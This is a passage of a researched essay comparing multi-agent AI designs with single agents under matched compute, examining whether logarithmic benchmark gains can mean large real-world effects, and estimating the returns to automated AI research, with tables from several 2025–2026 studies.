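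The World Team that played chess against Garry Kasparov in 1999 both discussed its moves and voted on them. For four months, members from over 75 countries argued about moves on a public forum, where Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old player who advised the team, shared detailed analysis. The team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won but wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Nobody ran a second game in which the same people voted without talking, so we can't tell how much the discussion added.

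The research organisation Ought tried dividing problems much more strictly, an approach it called factored cognition. Each person saw only a small part of a problem that the group had to solve together. In one version, programmers took ten-minute turns on a puzzle and relied on the notes and code that earlier participants had left. These exploratory trials didn't establish how well the approach would work on harder problems. People also read and write slowly, so notes take up much more of a ten-minute turn than they would for an AI.

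### PaCoRe, round by round

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PaCoRe*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to work in rounds of exchange. At the highest setting, the method has four steps:

1. The model makes 32 separate attempts at a problem.
2. A program keeps only the conclusion of each attempt and discards the reasoning behind it.
3. The model makes four new attempts. Each starts from the problem and the 32 conclusions, which the model can compare, correct or combine.
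4. The program reduces these four attempts to their conclusions too. The model reads them and makes one last attempt, which gives the final answer.

Discarding the reasoning gets around the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. The 37 attempts at a contest maths problem contain about 1.8 million tokens, while a single attempt is limited to about 131,000. When the team passed along the full reasoning instead, results got worse as the number of attempts grew.

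The model had to learn to use the conclusions of other attempts. Before this training, it gained little from the same procedure on programming problems, because it tended to ignore the conclusions and start from scratch. The team therefore used reinforcement learning on problems where copying the most common answer would often fail. In maths, the team kept only problems for which fewer than 9 of 24 earlier conclusions were right.

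The table shows results on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The original model is the one the team started from.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, one attempt | 48,000 | 75.4% |
| Original model, vote among 16 | 773,000 | 85.9% |
| Original model, vote among 256 | 12.4 million | 84.7% |
| PaCoRe, 4 attempts, then 1 | 243,000 | 88.1% |
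| PaCoRe, 16 attempts, then 1 | 869,000 | 92.9% |
| PaCoRe, 32 attempts, then 4, then 1 | 1.8 million | 94.5% |

Voting stopped helping at around 16 attempts, but PaCoRe kept improving. Its smallest setting beat a vote that used about 50 times as many tokens. Returns still diminished. The largest setting used seven times as many tokens as the smallest and missed roughly half as many maths problems. On programming contests, the same increase in tokens raised the score only from 75.8 to 78.2 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 93.2 per cent of the maths problems with about 16,000 tokens per problem, although each of its tokens probably took far more compute than each of PaCoRe's.

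The comparison with voting mixes the benefit of sharing findings with the benefit of training, because the votes came from the original model and PaCoRe's answers came from a model with extra training. Having the trained model make independent attempts and vote would separate the two, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

Some evidence suggests that sharing conclusions did more than help the model select an existing answer. As training went on, the model more often reached the right answer after reading only wrong conclusions, which a vote among those conclusions could not have done. Part of that increase may only reflect the model getting better at solving problems by itself.

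PaCoRe also provides some evidence against serial reasoning. With the same total number of attempts, making them in parallel and then combining them worked better than making them one after another, where each attempt was given only the previous one's conclusion.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

In PaCoRe, every attempt tackles the whole problem. A lead agent can instead divide the work, which helps only if the parts are fairly independent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compared a single agent with the three kinds of group and with a hybrid that has both a lead agent and exchange between the other agents. Each group had roughly the same total budget as the single agent.

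The table shows the single agent's success rate on five of the six task sets, and the relative change in that rate with each kind of group.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent | Exchange |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software faults | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
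| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at its operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a group, the lead agent assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two added almost nothing and used up part of the budget.

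The results for independent agents in this experiment are a poor guide to how well best-of-*N* works. The system joined the agents' outputs without a vote or any comparison, so it had no way to remove wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues also found that groups rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Stronger models might therefore gain less from groups on the same tasks, but they might also take on harder tasks where they again fail more than half the time. The threshold is only a rough guide, since sharing findings slightly improved results on the office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

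Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product built for tasks that can be split into parts. A lead agent plans a search, sends subagents to research different parts of the question, reads their findings and decides whether to send more. With Claude Opus 4 leading and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. When asked to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system found the answer and the single agent didn't. Searching in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

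But the group used far more compute. Compared with a chat, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens and a group uses about 15 times as many, by Anthropic's figures. On a public test of web research, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. So the 90 per cent gain could come largely from the extra tokens rather than from how the agents cooperate.

### One agent with the same budget

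Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of agent group the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning. Each question required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then that town's mayor. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8 per cent of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of group answered 38.8 per cent. With 10,000, the difference almost disappeared, at 42.6 and 42.3 per cent.

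Their explanation is that messages lose information. A message summarizes what its sender has read and worked out, and a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. An agent that has all the material can therefore do at least as well as one that has only the summaries, if it makes full use of what it has.

Real models don't always do that. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens in the material with random ones, a group that worked through the question in stages did better than the single agent. Debate also beat the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, scoring 47.0 per cent to 41.9 with a budget of 5,000 tokens, but a prompt that encouraged the single agent to think for longer raised its score to 45.5.

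*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) collected results from nine studies, including those of Tran and Kiela and of Kim and colleagues. Groups beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the model could make several independent attempts. Across 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average probably understates how often groups help.

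*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for small models. Three agents debating for three rounds did better than one agent, but no better than a vote among nine independent samples. Almost all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Oved and colleagues also got similar results when they compared evolutionary search with independent sampling.

The main exception in the review is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), in which groups did better than voting when both took a similar amount of time per task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi put the advantage at about 2 percentage points, based on only two comparisons. A fast method can still use many tokens, however, and the study's measure of time would not show this.

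Most of these tests give every agent the same question and the same material, so the agents have little to tell each other. The tests are good evidence that discussion adds little in that situation, but they provide much less evidence about groups whose members read different documents or run different experiments. Anthropic and Kim et al. found the largest gains in groups of that kind.

### What a group of copies loses

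In a debate where everyone reads everyone else's answer, the cost rises much faster than the number of agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated how many independent samples the same tokens would buy. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, the number is

*K* × *T* + (*T* − 1) × *K* × (*K* − 1) × *r*

where *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. If *r* is one half, a three-round debate among five agents costs as much as 35 independent samples. With fifty agents, it costs as much as 2,600, so ten times as many agents use 74 times as many tokens.

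Having subagents report only to a lead agent avoids most of these messages, but the whole system may then have to wait for the slowest subagent. This could happen in Anthropic's system, where the lead agent also couldn't redirect subagents while they were working.

Agents also duplicate work. When Anthropic's lead agent gave vague instructions to research a shortage of computer chips, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others did the same research on 2025 supply chains. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. More precise instructions reduced these problems, but writing them also takes compute.

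This overhead may explain why the best groups in current tests are small. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents exchanged answers. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. But lower token use doesn't show that eight agents build the best applications.

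Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and discussion can make this worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate general knowledge and reasoning questions for three rounds. The copies ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence when the agents have read each other's answers.

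In another test, the agents had useful information to share. Five copies had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts, which favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time, but the debating group did so only 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its own extra facts in only 6 per cent of cases. An agent that had picked the wrong candidate almost never switched if the other four agreed with it.

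This model is small and old, and a stronger one might share its facts much more reliably. The test still shows that agents given different information also have to pass it on and use what they receive.

Errors can also spread from one agent's work to the next. Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and groups with a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' working and measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. Groups' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, so the larger figures are a poor guide to how often the final answer was wrong.

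### Could copies cooperate better than people?

Copies of an AI have some advantages that the World Team lacked. They share the same knowledge, vocabulary and file formats, so they can start without teaching each other first. They can also read a long report in seconds, and they have no career or reputation to protect when someone else's idea is better. PaCoRe shows that developers can train a model to make better use of other attempts, so groups could probably achieve more than the failures of untrained models suggest.

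Kim and colleagues suggest that models could pass their internal calculations to each other directly instead of using words, which might reduce communication overhead and lose less information. They offer this as a direction for research and didn't test it. It would be a step towards Yudkowsky's idea of copying one team member's understanding of a position into a hundred others.

Developers could also make the agents more varied, for example by using different models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical agents. But variety often means including weaker models. When Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research, those with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model, while those that exchanged answers scored 2 points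 higher, mostly because of their strongest member. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixing two small models made their errors less correlated but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points.

Copies that share the same knowledge are easy to coordinate but have less to tell each other. A superintelligence could avoid much of this problem by giving its copies different documents to read or different designs to test. Each copy would then have something new to report, in a form the others could use immediately. A thousand such copies might gain far more from sharing than a thousand copies reading the same documents, but Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine agents, and PaCoRe combined only 32 attempts at a time.

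## Do logarithmic gains in score mean small effects in the world?

Most of the evidence so far consists of scores, such as the share of problems a model solves or its rating against an opponent. These scores often rise with the logarithm of compute, but they don't directly measure practical results such as money saved or patients cured. If each further point has a much larger effect on those results than the last, the results can improve much faster than logarithmically with compute.

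### Straight lines and steep costs

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best-known charts of AI progress make it hard to see how much compute that progress takes. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart on which accuracy in a high-school maths contest rose in a straight line as compute increased. But the compute axis was logarithmic, so the compute needed for each equal gain in accuracy grew exponentially. Computer scientists usually associate that pattern with brute force.

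OpenAI's charts from 2020, which helped persuade developers to build larger models, have logarithmic scales on both axes. They plot the test loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. A straight line on such a chart is a power law, and for compute the relation was

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Suppose a developer wants to halve the loss by multiplying compute by a factor *k*.

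1. Halving the loss means that *k*^(−0.05) = 1/2.
2. Turning both sides upside down gives *k*^0.05 = 2.
3. Raising both sides to the power 20 gives *k* = 2^20, or about 1,050,000.

This matches the chart, on which the loss fell from 6 to 3 while compute grew a millionfold. Even cutting the loss by a tenth takes about eight times the compute. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord pointed out that halving the loss again would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that a third halving would probably be out of reach. In later measurements, the loss fell slightly more slowly than a power law predicts. Some loss will always remain, because no model can predict every next word.

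But the loss is a logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 6 means that the model typically gives that token about one chance in 400, and a loss of 3 means about one chance in 20. The same millionfold increase in compute therefore halved the loss and raised the probability twentyfold, though a customer can't tell from either number what the model can do.

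Ord also pointed out that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was a noticeable improvement, but people would expect that from 70 times the resources. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. In his view, this lowers the compute needed for every level of performance, but the amount needed still rises just as steeply as performance improves. He still accepted that effects in the world might scale much better than the technical measures.

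### What is the next step worth?

A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used that possibility to argue for spending more. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he accepted that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he claimed that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gave no data for the claim, and his company depends on investors believing it.

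The claim is easier to test if it is put in terms of compute. Let one step of intelligence be whatever a tenfold increase in compute buys, and suppose each step multiplies the value of the system's work by *m*. Then

value ∝ compute^(log₁₀ *m*)

| Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies value by | A thousandfold increase multiplies value by |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8 |
| 3.2 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 8,000 |

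If *m* is 3.2, value grows with the square root of compute, and if *m* is 10, it grows linearly. "Super-exponential" value would mean that *m* rises from one step to the next, so that returns eventually become better than linear. If *m* is below 10, the next purchase can still be worthwhile when the value starts far above the cost, but the cost grows faster than the value and eventually overtakes it.

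A good test of Altman's claim would compare what several generations of models are worth to the same customers doing the same work, with the compute behind each generation known. To support the claim, it would have to show *m* rising. Very little evidence of this kind is public. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, a February 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant asked whether any existed. They noted that if a task is worth the hourly wage of the person who would otherwise do it, a model that handles tasks twice as long is worth twice as much. That can't repay the cost of more than a doubling of compute, though the participant thought valuing tasks by wages alone was too simple to be plausible.

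Revenue gives a rough check. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. These figures give an *m* of a little over 7, which would be a good return but slightly worse than linear. The comparison is loose because it sets one company's revenue against an industry-wide trend. Revenue can also rise because more people hear about an unchanged product, and it leaves out any value customers get beyond what they pay. One year's growth can't show whether *m* is rising.

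### What would an IQ of 1,000 mean?

Another way to judge an increase in compute is to convert it into IQ points, usually by matching two S-shaped curves. Models typically go from 10 to 90 per cent on a benchmark over about one tenfold increase in effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms). On some IQ tests, people's chance of answering a question correctly goes from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves measure the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases, or a billion billion times as much effective compute.

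The estimate is very rough. Some benchmarks take half a tenfold step and others take two, so each step could add 25 to 100 points, and reaching 1,000 could take 9 to 36 steps. Results from IQ-style tests that models are unlikely to have seen in training suggest even slower progress. The leading models' scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. At 15 to 20 points per step, reaching 1,000 would take 45 to 60 steps.

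A more basic objection is that the curve comes from how test designers choose problems. They don't publish benchmarks that models have already mastered, and they pick problems hard enough to last a year or two, so scores would follow much the same curve however fast AI was improving. The conversion also compares a whole benchmark with a single IQ question. Mixing easy and hard problems stretches a benchmark's curve, so this mismatch probably makes the figure of 50 too low.

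IQ may not mean anything at such values. A conventional score gives a person's rank in the population, with 100 as the average and 15 points to a standard deviation. About one person in 740 scores above 145, and about one in a billion would score above 190. With around eight billion people alive, nobody's rank could put them much above 195. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, which is too high to correspond to a rank in any population.

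Someone could instead define high IQ scores by contests, so that a mind with an IQ of 300 reliably beats one with 200, which reliably beats one with 100. This scale would work like Elo ratings and have no upper limit in principle. But contests in mathematics might rank minds differently from contests in business, and the gap in ability between one level and the next would depend on the contest.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the same forum, makes the broader point that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much without assumptions about the scale. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability is proportional to the time horizon, that one update was a bigger advance than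 everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Progress looks steady, though, when measured by the share of METR's tasks completed, which rises by only about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon.

### How effects can outrun scores

A small gain matters a great deal when it carries a system past a threshold. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes 90 per cent. The improvement is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it could turn a tool that needs constant supervision into one that works alone. This calculation exaggerates the effect for agents that notice and repair their mistakes.

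Skill can also compound across the levels of a project. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. If a large project has five levels of planning and loses a factor of two at each, it takes 32 times as long. The essay predicts that a superintelligence will have its largest advantage in complex, difficult and novel work.

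A system's effects can also depend on whether its price falls below some threshold. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a system doing human-level work for 10 cents an hour would have massive effects, while the same system at $10,000 an hour might at first change very little. Altman wrote in his post that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the price would fall from $10,000 to 10 cents in five years, and most of the effect would come years after the system reached its benchmark score.

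A very expensive answer can be worth buying once. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that logarithmic returns might matter little if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't, but leaves open whether one could. In a small example from Epoch AI's test on Erdős's problems, one of Astra's solutions cost $405, over the $300 limit.

Small differences in ability can also have large effects in contests where the winner takes nearly everything. The essay on measuring capability gives the example of the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who didn't run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than an ordinary professional. Yet the best players earn and win many times more than the rest. Similarly, an AI that designs slightly better drugs than its rivals might win most of the patents. But this effect depends on the gap between competitors. If every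 company multiplies its compute by ten, the contest may end the same way, and patients gain only the improvement in the drugs.

Solving one problem can also open up others. Suppose each solved problem opens two new ones, and a system can solve 45 per cent of the problems it meets. Starting from one solved problem, it solves ten on average, including the first, before running out. At 55 per cent, it has about a one in three chance of never running out. This assumes that new problems are no harder than old ones. If they get steadily harder, the system eventually runs out at either starting success rate.

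In 1905, while working full time at the Swiss patent office, Albert Einstein proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a post on LessWrong, argues that he was only a little better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections but achieved far more. Small gains in ability near his level might therefore bring very large gains in output.

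Readers of the post offered other explanations. Einstein may have made the easiest discoveries just before others would have, so his record would measure his lead over his rivals rather than what his ability could achieve in any period. He may also have stood out more for creativity, or for a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas, than for reasoning power. The most successful physicist of a century is also likely to have been lucky. *Intermediate Superintelligence* says that physicists apparently think someone else would soon have found special relativity, but that general relativity might have taken much longer. Even if they are right about general relativity, one case can't show how output rises with ability.

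### How effects can lag behind scores

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow until they spoil any prediction. If an error doubles every *d* days, a forecast remains useful for

*d* × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error) days

In the weather forecasts discussed earlier, *d* is one day, because each extra day needs measurements twice as precise. Each extra day also needs more compute. A weather model with boxes half as wide in every direction takes 16 times the compute, counting its extra time steps. If halving the width of the boxes also halves the error, a thousand times more compute adds about two and a half days, and only if the initial measurements improve too.

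Missing data sets a harder limit. If a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, even the best possible doctor is right only half the time until the blood test comes back. With a thousand times more thought, the doctor might come up with a better test, but would still have to wait for the result. Other jobs depend on the pace of another person or a machine. A customer support agent has to wait for the customer to reply, and a crane operator can't lift faster than the crane.

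Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, extend the argument about weather to companies and countries. They expect AI to surpass people in engineering, programming and much of science, where others can judge work on its own merits soon after it is finished. They don't expect the same for strategies that take years to produce results, because these depend on many people whose actions are hard to predict. Beyond some horizon, they argue, a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI, and expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage.

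Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, collected by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
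| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to running a large company. If it were, boards would choose people from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average, but they pay large sums to people who score lower than doctors.

This is good evidence that chief executives need qualities besides a high test score. It is weaker evidence that extra ability would help them little, because the table shows who gets the job, not who does it well. Among the chief executives, those with higher average scores ran larger firms and earned more. The data also cover only the human range. A machine far outside that range might find strategies that no chief executive has considered, although the table contains no evidence that it would.

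The line between short and long tasks is also less clear than the argument requires. One reader objected that scientists follow long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. A strategist can also revise a plan along the way instead of foreseeing everything at the start. A ship's captain who can't predict storms a month ahead can still cross an ocean safely by checking a three-day forecast every morning. A system that revises its plans faster and more accurately than its rivals could gain a lot even if it can't predict any further ahead than they can.

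Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse and take years to show results. A company that builds a factory for a product that nobody wants ten years later can't easily correct the mistake, however quickly it notices.

### What happens when compute stops growing

Logarithmic returns don't prevent steady progress as long as the input grows exponentially. If a score rises by *b* points for each tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the score rises by

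*b* × log₁₀ *g* points a year

If *g* is constant, this number is the same every year. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms add another factor of three. Effective compute therefore grows about twelvefold a year, or slightly more than one tenfold step.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, and Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. That works out at 13 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If the same rate held, slower growth in compute would have these effects:

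| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Index points a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 times | 3 times | 14 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 10 |
| None | 3 times | 6 |
| None | None | 0 |

The third row is probably optimistic, because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms, though AI systems that did the research themselves might make up some of the loss. The index may also not reflect the underlying rate accurately. The essay on measuring capability notes that the index's apparent acceleration in 2024 came just as designers introduced many new tests of reasoning, which separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests did.

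Compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. Five years of that growth multiplies it by 1,024, so a $1 billion training run would be followed by one costing about $1 trillion, unless chips became cheaper. In the 2026 discussion, Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He thought developers still had room for perhaps two more tenfold increases in compute for reinforcement learning.

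If compute stopped growing, its effects wouldn't stop immediately. Prices could keep falling, and companies could take years to find uses for existing models. But score gains would soon slow. A developer that adds the same number of chips every year, instead of multiplying its stock, takes nine years to go from one year's worth of chips to ten, and another ninety to reach a hundred.

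## How much faster would AI research go with far more AI researchers?

If a developer's compute stopped growing, its models could still improve through better software, which includes training methods, data, model designs and ordinary code. AI systems, possibly a great many of them, may take over the work of finding those improvements.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the 10 trillion or so tokens that OpenAI's chips could generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model generates when it spends up to eight hours on an AI research task. It assumes that AI systems as good as top human researchers will cost about as much to run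 as today's models.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Economists usually answer questions about extra researchers with a model from Charles Jones, who also treated ideas as recipes. In a common version, the rate of progress depends on how much research people do and on how far the technology has already come:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, such as the amount of research that AI software can do on one chip. *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

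The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If two engineers separately find the same way to shorten a training run, they save no more computing time than one would have.

| λ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times |
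|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 126 | 15,800 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 251 |

All three rows follow power laws. Even with λ at 0.4, each tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the pace by 2.5, which is much better than a logarithmic return.

If the number of researchers then stayed fixed, the pace would fall again, because ideas get harder to find. The exponent β measures how quickly this happens. With β at 0.5, the same researchers make progress at about 71 per cent of their original pace once the technology has doubled, and at half that pace once it has quadrupled. Kortum's model, which treats research as random draws, gives one reason for this. As the best result so far improves, fewer new draws beat it.

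Chan and colleagues cite evidence of this from computer hardware, farming and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) question the usual explanation, that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they found that the average number of patents companies produce for a given amount of R&D has been rising, while companies' growth, after accounting for growth in their patents, has declined. But patent counts don't measure how much each patent improves the technology, so this is weak evidence that β is small.

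### When research speeds itself up

The number of human researchers doesn't rise automatically when AI software improves, but the number of AI researchers can. If new software does the same work with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. With a fixed stock of chips and fully automated research, effort is therefore proportional to the level of technology, or *E* = *c* × *A*, where *c* is a constant. Putting this into the formula gives

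growth rate of *A* = θ × *c*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, and the software doubles in efficiency.

1. The number of researchers doubles, which multiplies the pace by 2^0.7, or about 1.62.
2. Ideas become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.
3. Progress is now about 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 87 per cent as long as the last.

If β were 0.9, the second step would divide the pace by 1.87, and the next doubling would take 15 per cent longer than the last. Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the ratio λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or *r*.

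When *r* stays above 1, the doublings come so quickly that the formula predicts infinite technology within a finite time. In the example, this takes less than eight times as long as the first doubling. Physical limits make that impossible, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates for three areas of AI research and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. With these values, if software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which most versions of the model rule out. With the same *r*, the same acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months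 if λ were 0.5.

### Estimates from chess programs and AI papers

Researchers estimate *r* from periods when technology and research effort both grew steadily. In the model, *r* is then the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. If a program's efficiency doubled three times while the number of people working on it doubled twice, *r* would be 1.5.

The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers estimate the gain in Elo from each update. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measures effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. Its estimate of *r* is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. However, tests are experiments, so this estimate may be more a measure of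 the returns to testing than of the returns to having more people think.

Epoch AI also examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. Its median estimates were all above 1, but each relied on a single average rate of progress. Its estimate for the whole US economy was only about 0.25.

In a later analysis for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured effort by the number of published papers. They got the highest value, about 1.9, for language models.

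*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, also examines whether AI research could speed itself up, by comparing several rates of improvement. The compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running one about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. The report settles on a halving time of about 6 months for both training and running models, and concludes that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

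In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted the historical evidence for limited compute and for AI researchers becoming smarter. They gave *r* a median of 1.2 and a wide range.

| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
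| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

The chess range is a 95 per cent interval, those from Ho and Whitfill are 90 per cent intervals, and the last rests partly on judgement. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it have problems.

Counting language papers to measure research effort leaves out work in other fields that helped language models, such as the computer vision research that inspired their residual connections. Measuring effort by AI companies' own staff and computers misses academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort in companies, so including it would raise the estimate of *r*.

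Correcting other errors would lower the estimated speedup. Chan and colleagues point out that software and computing power improved together, and that some software ideas bring large gains only in large training runs. Historical estimates may therefore credit researchers with progress that depended on more chips and wouldn't continue if compute were fixed.

Davidson and Houlden used their range to forecast what would happen if a company replaced every researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Their median guess was that software would at first improve about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. If extra speed counts the same as extra researchers, a speed-up of 8 implies an exponent of only about 0.3. The exponent is this low partly because the AIs would have no more compute for experiments than the people they replaced.

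They put the chance that progress would then accelerate further at about 60 per cent. They also saw about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce at least three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of ten years' worth. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and had little confidence in the exact numbers.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

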